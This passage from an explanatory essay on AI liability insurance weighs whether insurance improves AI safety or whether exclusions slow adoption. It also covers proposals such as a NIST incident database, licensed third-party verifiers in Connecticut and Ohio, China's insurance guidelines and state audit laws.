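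Other academic papers lean optimistic but do not settle this dispute. *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) expects prices, underwriting standards and well-chosen exclusions to encourage responsible use of AI, but concedes that opaque systems are very hard to assess. *Operational Agency* (2026) predicts that AI liability insurance will come to reward specific safety practices, as it says cyber insurance did. But cyber insurance is a doubtful precedent, because the paper acknowledges that cyber insurers have struggled to identify which controls reduce risk.

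Trout's 2025 article, the most detailed defense of the idea that insurance makes AI safer, suggests that insurance will make the least difference to ordinary mistakes, such as misquoted prices. Trout finds much less room for improvement with small risks and accidents that harm a company's own customers, because a business that keeps treating its customers badly will lose them with or without insurance. Insurance could help most with catastrophes that harm outsiders, and the article recommends compulsory cover for a few major AI developers, ideally from an insurer they own jointly. Trout now works at AIUC but did the research before joining and without its funding.

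A small business could still benefit just from applying for insurance. The owner of a furniture shop might fill out an insurer's application form and consider for the first time whether the shop's support agent can issue refunds. But nobody has yet shown, by comparing insured and uninsured agents, whether the insured ones make fewer costly mistakes.

### Whether exclusions slow adoption

CSIS argues that for many businesses, "an activity that cannot be insured is an activity that is effectively prohibited". Its main example is from 2012, when the United States and its European allies cut off liability insurance for tankers carrying Iranian oil. Nearly all major oil ports require that insurance, so shipowners stopped taking the cargo and Iran's exports plummeted. CSIS expects AI adoption in the United States to slow if AI exclusions become normal at the next round of renewals.

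The tankers stopped because the port demanded proof of insurance, but a shop that wants a support agent on its website doesn't need anyone's permission. The argument is stronger for a software company whose customers insist that it carry E&O cover without an AI exclusion, or for a contractor bidding on public work. If exclusions slow adoption anywhere, they should do so first among small suppliers like these, which can't absorb a large loss or negotiate special terms.

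CSIS names no company that has delayed or dropped an AI agent because it couldn't get insurance, and public examples are hard to find. The nearest evidence is a survey, cited by Trout and colleagues, in which about 60 percent of business leaders said they had deliberately slowed their use of AI over concerns about errors and malfunctions. Those concerns were not about missing insurance, though Trout and colleagues call it "no coincidence" that most businesses also want AI insurance. A bank, for example, might hold back an agent that gives customers wrong balances even if an insurer offered to pay for every complaint.

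AIUC estimates that the United States could lose about $200 billion of economic output over a decade without insurers' help. It started with an International Monetary Fund forecast that AI will raise US output by up to 5.4 percent in ten years, or about $2 trillion on AIUC's assumptions. It then lowered the country's AI readiness score in the forecast, which removed about a tenth of the gain. The estimate therefore depends on how far AIUC chose to lower the score, and it uses no data on businesses that went without cover.

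Business spending on frontier AI grew by more than 300 percent in 2025, while most insurance policies had no wording about AI. Uncertainty about cover didn't stop businesses from adopting it, but the growth is weak evidence of how they would respond to an exclusion. Many believed their existing policies covered AI, and some were probably right. They may act differently if a policy explicitly excludes generative AI.

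Cyber risk is a better comparison, since general liability insurers did exclude it. Trout and colleagues cite estimates that insurance covers only 1 to 10 percent of all cyber losses. Businesses kept moving their records and sales online anyway, because the savings were large and their competitors were doing the same. An AI agent that replaces much of a call center also offers large savings, so a business may well accept some uninsured risk to use one. By contrast, when insurers suddenly stopped covering terrorism after September 11, 2001, large construction projects stalled, because bank loans often required that coverage. Lenders don't generally require insurance for AI agents, but a costly enough disaster could lead them to.

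#### Exclusions as a reason to take care

Some observers think exclusions will make businesses more careful. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* says that insurers' worries about cyberattacks in the 2010s made safety standards such as multi-factor authentication common. The history by Woods and Wolff gives insurers much less credit for improving security in most of that decade. Where insurers did spread such controls, they did it by requiring them as a condition of cover, and an insurer can't set conditions for covering a risk it has excluded.

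The earlier retailer example is a better argument for this view. The retailer paid for refund checks when it had no insurance and skipped them when it had a policy with a flat price, so an exclusion could make it safer than badly priced cover would. But an exclusion has this effect only if the retailer knows about it, and Kenneally believes many companies don't. It also fails for a company that couldn't pay for the harm anyway. A startup with $100,000 in the bank has little more to lose from a $5 million claim than from a $100,000 one, and its victims would go uncompensated.

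### What public measures would give insurers

Besides the federal backstop for catastrophes, CSIS wants governments to supply information that insurers can't easily gather alone. Its first proposal is a federal incident database at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). One part would collect voluntary, anonymous reports and would copy the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. Pilots and air traffic controllers send that system tens of thousands of reports of near misses a year in return for confidentiality and some protection from penalties. The other part would make companies report severe incidents in health care and critical infrastructure, which would probably require a new law. An Illinois law from July 2026 already gives developers of frontier models 72 hours to report a critical safety incident.

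The database would help an underwriter estimate how often agents fail and in what ways. Schwarcz and Wolff also want compulsory reporting, because companies have strong reasons to hide their failures and voluntary reports are distorted. To calculate a failure rate, an underwriter would need to know how many agents are in use. Three hundred recorded wrong payments in a year would be one for every ten agents if 3,000 agents made payments, but one for every 10,000 if three million did. The underwriter also couldn't tell from near misses what a claim would cost.

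CSIS's second proposal is a working group of state and federal regulators, convened by the NAIC. It would recommend how broad AI exclusions should be, map the gaps they leave across the country, and set a deadline for insurers to declare whether each line of business covers AI, excludes it or is silent. Lloyd's did much the same for cyber. Insurers would mainly learn what they have already promised to cover. An insurer that found AI losses in its E&O, cyber and general liability policies could add them up and charge for them, or it might exclude them. CSIS accepts that a deadline would produce some new exclusions.

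#### Licensed verifiers

Insurers can't see everything inside a customer's business, so another CSIS proposal would have governments license independent organizations to check AI systems against measurable standards. The nonprofit Fathom developed this idea and paid for the CSIS paper. A Connecticut law signed in June 2026 lets the state license up to five verifiers in a pilot starting in July 2027. The state will set the outcomes it wants, and the verifiers will write the technical criteria and check particular uses of AI against them. Participation is voluntary, but a business that passes can use the result as evidence if somebody sues it. A bill in Ohio would go further and presume that a verified business is not liable for the harms the verifier checked for, unless the other side has clear evidence of serious misconduct.

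A verifier could tell an underwriter whether a retailer's agent has the refund limit stated in the retailer's insurance application. It could also save each insurer from repeating the same inspection. Cautious insurers would then be less likely to lose customers to insurers that ask fewer questions, which has been one of the main failures of cyber insurance.

Law professor Gabriel Weil objects in AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* that developers would typically choose and pay their own verifiers, which gives the verifiers a reason to be lenient. He proposes compulsory insurance instead. CSIS replies that verifiers would need a public license, and that the Connecticut and Ohio plans forbid verifiers' staff to work for the companies they check or own shares in them. Verifiers would still fear losing clients under those rules, and AIUC's auditors have the same problem.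 Insurers could reduce it by tracking claims and giving discounts only for approval from verifiers whose approved customers have fewer losses.

#### China's guidelines and US audit laws

China is using insurance to speed up AI adoption. On March 2, 2026, four government bodies issued 20 guidelines on insurance for science and technology, according to CSIS's paper. The guidelines name AI as a priority for specialized policies and call for a national system of risk reserves, with pilot zones around Beijing, the Yangtze River Delta and the Greater Bay Area in the south.

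Reserves would help a Chinese insurer pay unusually large losses, and state backing would encourage it to sell cover before it has much data. Neither would help it tell careful customers from careless ones. CSIS reports that premiums for technology insurance in China grew by about 44 percent in 2025, compared with 7.4 percent for the whole industry. That growth came before the guidelines, and technology insurance covers far more than AI, so the figures aren't evidence that the guidelines work.

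The United States has no comparable national policy, but CSIS reports that two states, Illinois and New York, now make developers of frontier models hire outside auditors. Neither state licenses the auditors or sets rules to keep them independent, so CSIS fears developers will pick their own reviewers and only file the paperwork. An insurer worried about one faulty model causing claims from hundreds of customers would want to know how well the developer tests new versions and how quickly it can withdraw a bad one. Auditors could supply that information if insurers were allowed to read their findings. But the auditors would have no reason to examine the tools and permissions a retailer gives its own agent, so the retailer's insurer would still have to check those or rely on a verifier.
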